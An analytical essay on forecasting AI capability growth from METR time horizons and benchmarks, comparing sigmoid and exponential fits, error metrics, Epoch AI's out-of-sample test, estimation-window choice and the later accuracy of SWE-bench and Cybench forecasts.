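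Ge and colleagues suggest that base models improved exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then slowed as scaling became too expensive. Reasoning arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and kept overall ability growing. Their fit puts base ability's inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning's on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

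They also prove that a product of sigmoids levels off after the last inflection. But this follows from their assumption that every component has a ceiling, and they acknowledge that their model needs new breakthroughs for growth to continue. The data determine only the dates, and at most seven of the 15 models provide information about the reasoning curve.

The version with exponentials shows how much the mismatched metrics distort the table. It becomes an ordinary exponential when $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, so its best possible MSE cannot be worse than METR's 339.93. Its MSE in the table is 2,874.67, more than eight times as high. The curve's shape therefore cannot explain the gap. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to individual passes and failures, under mild prior assumptions about its parameters, and a curve that fits those results well can still have a large error in squared minutes.

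### Errors in squared minutes

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has an estimated horizon of 162 minutes. A curve that is 10% too high there has a squared error of $16.2^2\approx262$ squared minutes. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. A curve that gave it 200 seconds would be wrong by a factor of 100, but its squared error would be only $3.3^2\approx11$ squared minutes. If the errors were computed on the logs of the horizons instead, the squared error for GPT-2 would be about 2,300 times as large as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

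Ge and colleagues do not report the sigmoid's ceiling, but their MSE puts an upper bound on it. The squared errors of the 15 models add up to $15\times27.37\approx411$, so the curve cannot miss any horizon by more than $\sqrt{411}\approx20$ minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was at most about 157 minutes at its release. GPT-5 was released after the inflection point, when the curve was already above half its ceiling, so the ceiling is at most about 314 minutes, or 5¼ hours.

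A ceiling of 200 minutes, for example, fits the published results fairly well. If the curve also passes through 162 minutes at the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the inflection date fixes its steepness. The next table compares this reconstructed sigmoid with four of METR's estimates. The last column uses QLIKE, the metric from the first section that targets the mean but depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast.

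| Model | METR's estimate | Reconstructed sigmoid | Squared error (minutes²) | Squared log error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.00002 seconds | 0.001 | 131 | 92,000 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 34 minutes | 29 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 58 minutes | 0.7 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 126 minutes | 112 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The sigmoid is close to the time horizons of the three recent models but off by a factor of about 92,000 for GPT-2. That miss adds a thousandth of a squared minute to the total squared error. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the models released since 2024, so it provides almost no information about the first five years of the series.

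METR's exponential has a total squared error of about 5,100 squared minutes. A single miss of 71 minutes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or 44% of the model's horizon, would account for all of it, and METR's usual error bars allow for larger misses. The difference between 27.37 and 339.93 could therefore come largely from noise in one or two recent estimates.

### Patton's result for curves that are all wrong

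More data would not necessarily settle which curve is better. In the first section, the best forecast depended on whether the metric targeted the mean, the median or something else. Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (2019) shows that even metrics with the same target can rank forecasts differently.

He considers the whole family of metrics that target the mean. Each has the form

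$$\phi(y)-\phi(z)-\phi'(z)\,(y-z),$$

where $z$ is the forecast, $y$ the outcome and $\phi$ any strictly convex function. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error, and $\phi(y)=-\log y$ gives QLIKE. Patton proves that all these metrics rank two forecasts in the same order if three conditions hold. The forecasters' models must have the correct form, their parameters must contain no estimation error, and one forecaster must have all the information the other has. If any of the conditions fails, the order can depend on the metric.

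One of his examples has an outcome that equals $x^2$ plus noise, where $x$ is normal with a mean and variance of 1. The forecaster wrongly assumes a straight line. She fits it by minimising a metric from the same family, with $\phi(y)=\tfrac{2}{a^2}e^{ay}$. When $a$ is positive, errors count more where the forecast is high. When $a$ is negative, they count more where it is low. As $a$ approaches 0, the metric becomes squared error. Patton's formulas give these lines for an unlimited amount of data:

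| Metric | Best line | Forecast at $x=0$ | Forecast at $x=1$ | Forecast at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=-0.5$ | $0.75+x$ | 0.75 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| Squared error | $2x$ | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| $a=0.25$ | $-3+4x$ | −3 | 1 | 13 |
| True mean | $x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 16 |

At $x=4$, three standard deviations above the mean, the forecasts range from 4.75 to 13, even though each line is the best possible under its own metric. A forecaster who assumed a curve in $x^2$ would find the true curve under all three metrics.

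Patton finds similar reversals in real forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff ranked first, a survey of professional forecasters second, and a survey of consumers third. The ranking changed when he used metrics that penalise overprediction more than underprediction, or the reverse, even though forecasting the mean minimises the expected error under all of these metrics.

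He concludes that forecasters need to know the exact metric in advance so they can choose the approximation that does best under it. He doesn't think it is enough to name the target quantity, which is one of the two options Gneiting offers.

Nobody has good reason to think that METR's horizons follow exactly an exponential or a sigmoid, so Patton's warning applies. Even a forecaster who wants the mean horizon in minutes still has to choose between squared error, which almost ignores GPT-2, and QLIKE, under which the reconstructed sigmoid scores very badly. Patton's theory also assumes a series whose statistical properties stay the same over time, but METR's series keeps growing. This growth makes the problem worse for squared error in minutes, because each large new horizon reduces the influence of all the earlier ones.

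### Later horizons above the ceiling

The 15 models to which Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid do not include Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR published an estimate of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their preprint. The sigmoid was at most 182 minutes when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, so it was more than 100 minutes too low for Opus 4.5. The squared error for Opus 4.5 alone is over 10,000, compared with 411 for all 15 fitted models together.

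The apparent slowdown therefore depended on which new model was added to the data. gjm's exponential, fitted in minutes to data ending with GPT-5, gives 3.9 hours for November 2025, between the estimates of 2.7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5. Adding only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes growth appear to slow, while adding only Opus 4.5 makes it appear to speed up. Opus 4.5's 95% interval included the sigmoid's value, so this estimate alone could not rule out the sigmoid.

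Stronger evidence came on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares the reconstructed sigmoid with an exponential that starts from GPT-5's horizon and doubles every seven months, the rate METR reported in 2025:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 4.8 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every seven months | 3.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
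| Reconstructed sigmoid | 2.7 hours | 3.0 hours |

The time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the highest ceiling consistent with the published MSE. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, at least three times that ceiling.

These comparisons mix two versions of METR's task suite. The 15 horizons and the original estimate for Opus 4.5 came from the first version, while the estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos came from the newer, larger one. A proper comparison would refit the sigmoid to horizons measured on the newer suite. The latest estimates are also the least certain, but METR's lowest alternative figure for Opus 4.6 on the full suite, 6.8 hours, is still above 5¼ hours.

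The later horizons are thus strong evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but not against sigmoids in general, because a forecaster can always refit the curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection. They also give little support to the seven-month exponential, which underestimated Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of almost three, compared with four for the sigmoid.

The model with separate base and reasoning curves is harder to judge because its forecast diverges from METR's exponential only in July 2026. METR's plot ends with Mythos in May, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so it has no horizons from the period when the plateau should appear.

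### Scott Alexander's criticism

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in a mock "Hall Of Fame" of misidentified sigmoids, in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The runners-up were solar power forecasts that predicted a levelling-off year after year, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off too soon. He reproduced a chart in which the next AI model released after the analysis was far above the sigmoid. He accepts that exponential growth must end eventually, but sees no reason to expect it to end at the time someone analyses it.

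Alexander describes the sigmoid as the trajectory that Ge and colleagues thought likely, but they were more cautious. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they did not aim to produce a rigorous forecast. However, they did claim that, on METR's current data, the inflection point had already passed, and Alexander's criticism of that claim has held up well.

As a default for people who do not understand what drives a trend, he proposes Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI progress from 2019 gives another seven years. He also gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years, which follows from

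$$P(\text{trend ends within } s \text{ years})=\frac{s}{7+s}$$

with $s=2$. Under this formula, seven years is the median. Alexander writes that the trend would last another seven years "on average", but the mean is infinite, because the chance of lasting beyond $s$ years shrinks only about as fast as $1/s$. Seven years is therefore the best forecast under absolute error, and squared error has no best forecast.

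The rule's estimate also depends on when the trend last changed. If growth sped up in 2024, the current trend is only two years old, and the same formula gives a 50% chance of another change within two years.

The paper later became a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, under the title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The original title was a question, with the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis". The new abstract keeps the claim that the inflection has passed and adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. It does not respond to Alexander or mention the later horizons.

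### Which scale measures capability?

One argument for the log scale is that exponential growth becomes a straight line, so each doubling gets equal weight. This is convenient, but it is a weak argument against a sigmoid, because whether growth is exponential is the point in dispute.

The argument from measurement noise is better because it assumes no particular trend. When measurement errors grow in proportion to the horizon, as METR's roughly do, least squares in minutes should give GPT-2's horizon about 24 million times the weight of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. Ordinary squared error gives them equal weight, as if METR had measured both to within the same number of minutes. Log errors remove most of this problem, and a forecaster can use them to fit a sigmoid as easily as an exponential.

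An opponent can reply that minutes and log minutes are both arbitrary measures of capability. Any increasing function of the horizon puts the models in the same order, but it can change the shape of the trend. Even the date of an inflection depends on the scale. Suppose someone measures capability by $h^k$ instead of $h$. Setting the second derivative of the transformed sigmoid to zero moves the inflection by

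$$\frac{\ln k}{\delta_1}.$$

Taking the square root of the horizon ($k=\tfrac12$) moves the reconstructed sigmoid's inflection from June 2025 back to March, and squaring the horizon ($k=2$) moves it to August. On the log scale the curve has no inflection, because its percentage growth rate falls from the start. The claim that the inflection has passed is therefore about the horizon in minutes, and connecting it to capability would require a separate argument.

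Nguyen and Fithian provide some support for using log minutes. Their statistical model gives each AI model an ability score, and a one-point increase in the score changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. After rescaling, these scores closely match the logarithms of METR's horizons ($R^2$ = 0.996), so on METR's tasks, equal ratios between horizons correspond to nearly equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian consider this partly a coincidence, because the relationship between human time and difficulty is not linear throughout, and they see no reason why the match should continue for longer tasks.

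The ability scale also rests on an assumption, because the model's logistic curve determines how far apart two success rates are. A different curve could fit about as well and space the abilities differently. Equal steps in the odds of passing METR's tasks also may not correspond to equal steps in economic value or danger. So the objection is correct about capability in general, but it is much weaker against a forecast of the horizon itself, such as the date when it reaches one month of work. That question is already defined in minutes, so the forecaster needs to consider only the noise when weighting the data.

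Forecasters can avoid much of the dispute by fitting growth curves directly to passes and failures, as Ge and colleagues did for their second model. Log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities of success, which are the same whether the horizon is written in minutes or in logs. Ge and colleagues could have compared their three versions by held-out log loss, but they used squared error in minutes. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss also fitted four growth curves to passes and failures, and none was clearly best. His 95% interval for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a curve whose growth rate rises.

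## Epoch's test of whether AI capabilities have accelerated

Most comparisons of growth curves for METR's time horizons scored each curve on the same data used to fit it, which favours flexible curves. In April 2026, Epoch AI instead compared eight curves by how well they predicted the performance of models released after the fitting period. To test whether AI capabilities had begun to improve faster, it checked whether curves that bend upward predicted later models' performance better than a single straight line did.

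### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI used the ECI, the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that tests whether models can write working machine learning code. It built the last two with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

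$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

These are the candidate curves, with $y$ for the capability score and $t$ for the years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
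| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ |

Epoch AI did not allow the log-augmented line or the quadratic to bend downward, and it did not include a sigmoid, so only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown. The study tests acceleration against steady growth and provides little evidence on the disputed question of whether METR's horizons are levelling off.

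Because $y$ is already the logarithm of the horizon, the single line is METR's usual exponential trend, and the curve called exponential is a double exponential. Epoch AI's hyperbola is also steeper than the one Valentin2026 fitted. As the time left before the singularity shrinks from a year to a month, the log horizon rises by $q\ln 12$ (about 2.5 for $q=1$) on Valentin2026's curve and by 11 times the constant $b$ on Epoch AI's, so a poor score for Epoch AI's hyperbola would not rule out Valentin2026's.

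### How Epoch AI scored the curves

Epoch AI fitted each curve by least squares to the models released up to a cutoff date and used it to predict later ones. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The earliest cutoffs ranged from January 2024 for METR's horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML. At each cutoff, Epoch calculated the RMSE for the next observation alone and for all observations within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to focus on the six-month window, as a compromise between having a real forecasting test and having only a short history of data.

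Choosing the distance in advance matters because someone who chose it after seeing the results might be able to choose which curve wins. Suppose one curve is always 2 points too low, while another is right at the cutoff but drifts off by half a point a month. With errors measured every day, the first has an RMSE of 2 at every distance. The second has an RMSE of 0.9 over three months, 1.7 over six, 2.6 over nine and 3.5 over twelve, so it wins the two shorter tests and loses the two longer ones.

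Epoch AI reports only RMSE, but it ranks curves by the mean of their RMSEs across cutoffs, which limits the influence of one bad period. If one curve has RMSEs of 1 and 8 at two cutoffs and another has 5 at both, the first has the lower mean, 4.5 against 5. Pooling the squared errors with equal weight would reverse the order, because the first curve's RMSE would be 5.7 and the second's would still be 5. When the forecast is for the next observation, each cutoff has a single error, so its RMSE equals the absolute error. If Epoch AI averaged those errors in the same way, its mean RMSE at that distance is the MAE.

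It also calculated errors with equal weight on each release and with equal weight on each day, interpolating between releases. Otherwise, a month with many releases would count for more than a quiet one. Suppose four record-setting models come out 20, 30, 40 and 180 days after the cutoff. A straight line is 1 point too low for the first three and 4 points too low for the last. A parallel line 4 points higher is 3 points too high for the first three and exactly right for the last. Their errors from day 20 to day 180 are:

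| Metric and weighting | Lower line | Higher line |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, by release | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| MAE, by release | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| RMSE, by day | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| MAE, by day | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Changing the weighting reverses the ranking here, while switching between squared and absolute error does not.

### Logged horizons and unlogged ECI scores

Whether AI capabilities have accelerated depends on the scale used to measure them. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so it counted steady doubling as constant growth rather than acceleration.

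It didn't take the logarithm of the ECI, and the method behind the index gives a good reason for this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated one capability score $C$ per model from 38 benchmarks and compared it with METR's horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models the two datasets shared and tested it on the rest, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.85. In minutes, the relationship was

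$$H=e^{3.69C-4.58}.$$

An error of 0.1 in $C$ therefore corresponds to an error of about 45% in the horizon, whether the model is weak or strong. The ECI is a rescaled version of $C$, so squared error in ECI points behaves roughly like squared log error in the horizon. Taking the logarithm of the ECI as well would have made steady doubling of the horizon look like a slowdown. The correspondence is only as accurate as the fit between $C$ and the horizon, and it is not guaranteed by Ho and colleagues' model, which includes no task lengths.

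Error metrics also affect the scores themselves. Epoch AI minimised log loss to build its math index and squared error to build the WeirdML index, whose adjusted scores are not simple passes and failures. The WeirdML index was the only measure that did not accelerate. Squared error alone probably does not explain this, because Ho and colleagues also used it to estimate the scores behind the ECI, which did accelerate.

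### Reasoning models improved faster

On the ECI, METR's horizons and the math index, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved about two to three times as fast. For a time horizon, a slope two to three times as steep means a doubling time one-half to one-third as long.

A single line fitted the WeirdML index best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML gives models unusually few resources, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and reward. Epoch AI therefore warns against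 assuming that other abilities sped up as much.

To see how much the ranking depended on a few AI models, Epoch AI re-ranked the curves after dropping single observations, or blocks of 10% of the observations for daily data. A curve joined the group of best performers if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials, so one trial was enough for a series with 20 or fewer releases. This lenient standard suits such short series, and Epoch AI describes it as an approximation, not a formal test. Several upward-bending curves stayed close to the best on individual measures, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

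The conclusions held when Epoch AI used only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or either of two daily series. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to come from how it selected or weighted releases. The evidence for the split is a little weaker. The split depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, which the smooth curves ignore. Someone forecasting in early 2024 couldn't have used that information, because OpenAI released o1-preview only that September. In its description of the method, Epoch AI does not explain how it fitted a reasoning line at cutoffs before then. It also notes that developers began to use more computing power when running models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) during the same few months, so the "reasoning" label covers several changes.

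### How much old data to keep after a break

If the trend broke in 2024, a forecaster has to decide whether to include earlier models in the fit. Leaving them out avoids mixing two growth rates, but the few remaining observations give a noisy estimate. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that using only the data after a break is often not the best choice, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened.

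The simplest version of their argument uses an average. Suppose a forecaster estimates yearly growth, on the log scale, from $v_1$ observations before a break and $v_2$ after it. Each observation has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the break changed the true growth rate by $\lambda\sigma$. The old observations pull the average towards the old rate, which creates a bias of $\lambda\sigma v_1/(v_1+v_2)$, while the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/(v_1+v_2)$. The expected squared error for the next observation is then

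$$\sigma^2\left[1+\frac{1}{v_1+v_2}+\lambda^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2\right].$$

The 1 is noise in the outcome, which no forecaster can avoid. This table gives the other two terms together when there are four new observations:

| Old observations kept | Small break ($\lambda=0.5$) | Large break ($\lambda=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 2.61 |

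After a small break, even 16 old observations are better than none. After a large one, a single old observation already makes the forecast worse. Comparing the formula with and without the old data shows that including all of them helps when

$$\lambda^2<\frac1{v_1}+\frac1{v_2}.$$

Pesaran and Timmermann prove more generally that a forecaster should keep a larger share of old data if the break is small, if there are few new observations, or if the noise increased at the break. The last two conditions hold for METR's series, where the latest horizons are few and have the widest error bars. But the break is also large, with a growth rate two to three times as high afterward, which is a reason to drop old data.

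Would absolute error lead to a different choice? If the forecast error is normal with bias $b$ and standard deviation $s$, and $b$ is small compared with $s$, then

$$\text{RMSE}\approx s+\frac{b^2}{2s},\qquad \text{MAE}\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\left(s+\frac{b^2}{2s}\right).$$

The two differ only by a constant factor, so either one leads to using nearly the same amount of old data. Pesaran and Timmermann derive their results for squared error but note that their practical methods can use other loss functions.

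Those methods try many starting dates. A forecaster can use the date that predicted best in a recent test period, or average the forecasts from all of them. In simulations with 100 to 200 observations, the best method depended on the size, timing and type of break. Averaging without first estimating the date of the break did well when the break was small. Large breaks were easier to locate, so estimating the date first helped, but the estimate could still be poor. When large breaks came after 75 of 100 observations, the average estimate was observation 62.

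AI forecasters have far fewer observations than that. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three observations per unknown parameter, which means four to six for a straight line and six to nine for a quadratic. Epoch AI required only four or five observations in its earliest windows, so its first tests of the more complex curves must have been especially noisy.

### METR's growth rate since 2019, 2023 and 2024

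With its new task suite in January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting dates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes on that suite. Extending each trend from there gives:

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later | Time until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 32 months |
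| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 21 months |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 14 months |

The one-year forecast is the starting horizon multiplied by $2^{365/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time in days. For 2023, that is $320\times2^{365/130.8}\approx2{,}214$ minutes, or 37 hours.

All three trends come from least squares on the log scale, so the nearly fivefold range between the forecasts doesn't come from the error metric. A forecaster who can't choose between them gets 50 hours by averaging the three one-year forecasts, or 40 by averaging their logarithms and converting back. The choice of scale for the average therefore changes the forecast much less than the choice of starting date does.

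gjm's exponential, fitted in minutes, doubled every 4.5 months, or about 137 days. That is close to METR's trend since 2023, because a late starting date removes the early models that squared error in minutes almost ignores. A forecaster who wants to emphasise recent growth can do so more openly by choosing the date and keeping the log scale.

The trend since 2024 could overstate future growth because it may include the one-off jump that Epoch AI found. Suppose a horizon doubles every six months but also jumps once by an extra factor of two when a new method arrives. A single line fitted to the logarithms of six observations at six-month intervals, three before the jump and three after it, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, even though the horizon doubled every six months both before and after the jump. Epoch AI's separate lines avoid this mistake, but each is fitted to fewer observations.

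Dropping observations increases the uncertainty of a slope more than that of an average. With equally spaced observations, the variance of the slope is inversely proportional to $n(n^2-1)$, so using only the latest five of ten observations makes the variance about eight times as large. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Those endpoints lead to time horizon forecasts of 57 and 26 hours, respectively, after one year. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024.

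The choice of tasks also affected the later trends. On METR's old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, which would give 25 hours after a year instead of 37. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 changed only from 195.8 to 196.5 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

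The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the faster trend since 2024 but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Dror Poleg's dashboard, with data to April 2026, puts METR's doubling time at about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so neither had changed much.

Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes how one forecaster, who now works at METR, dealt with the same choice. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, the forecaster raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and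 the forecaster raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, slightly above even the forecast from the trend since 2024. The forecaster did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and relied partly on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

### Why four growth curves scored almost the same

A Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026 fitted four growth curves to METR's task results and could not distinguish between them. The curves were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. The reanalysis estimated each curve together with the AI models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties. The squared error of the predicted probabilities was about 0.067 for all four curves. Their total log scores, which measure how much probability the fitted curves gave to results left out of the fitting one at a time, differed by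 at most about 6 points.

The tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaving out one result at a time barely tests a growth curve. Someone predicting whether Claude Opus 4.5 passes a particular task can estimate its ability from its results on all the others. The growth curve adds very little to that estimate, so curves that forecast quite different futures will get similar scores. Epoch AI's test is harder because it removes every model released after the cutoff, leaving only the curve to predict those models' abilities.

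In one scenario of the reanalysis, changing the curve moved the forecast more than changing the definition of the target. With equal weight on the quadratic and the power law, the average forecast date for AI models to reach a horizon of 125 years at 80% reliability was April 2031. Using a straight line instead made the date about 1.7 years later. Defining 80% reliability by tasks of average difficulty for their length, instead of by a random task of that length, made it about 0.9 years earlier.

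### A benchmark forecast for early 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) also used RMSE to choose among six ways to predict the best score on a benchmark, then published forecasts that people can now check. Some methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date, using a sigmoid. Others first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a score with a sigmoid.

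One measure of ability was an Elo rating, based on which of two models' answers users preferred. The other, PC-1, was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation between models. Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks with an expanding window, as Epoch AI later did. The RMSEs for the best models at each stage were as follows, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score:

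| Measure of ability | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date with PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used the runner-up, release date with Elo, because almost every leading model had a public Elo rating.

The choice of models affected this comparison too. Across all models, not just the best ones, compute alone predicted scores more accurately than release date alone, with an RMSE of 0.102 versus 0.146. Release date was the better predictor when only the best models were counted and Elo or PC-1 was used as a middle step. Release date is probably a poor predictor of the scores of small models that were never meant to lead the field.

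They made a low and a high forecast for January 2026. The low one assumed a simple agent, basic software that lets a model run commands and edit files, and the high one used the best results from public leaderboards. The low forecast was 54% and the high forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the forecasts were 55% and 66%.

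OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% by late February. UW-Madison Data Science's *SWE-bench* lists 74.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a leaderboard that runs every model with the same shell-based agent. Anthropic measured 89% for the same model on a subset of 35 Cybench challenges.

| Forecast | January 2026 forecast | Score around that time | Error |
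|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 74.4% | 20 points too low |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 89% | 23 points too low |

The RMSE of these three forecasts is about 0.18, nearly twice the 0.095 from the backtest. Three errors are too few to measure the method's accuracy, and the agents and tasks do not match exactly. The backtest was also easier, because some of its evaluation periods lasted only two months, while these forecasts were made almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models, and two of the three were too low.

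The high forecast for SWE-bench looks better when judged by dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. CodeSOTA's *SWE-bench Verified Agentic* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026. Their forecast that simple agents would reach 90% in January 2028 was far too late. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with Mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026. According to Simon Willison, Mini-SWE-agent is the agent behind the shell-based leaderboard.

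Flaws in the benchmark make the errors harder to interpret. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. If models cannot solve any of these 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, but Pimpale and colleagues' sigmoid assumed a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems and solutions, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. The high forecast may therefore have missed because of faulty tests, and the later scores above 90% may overstate how much the models had improved.
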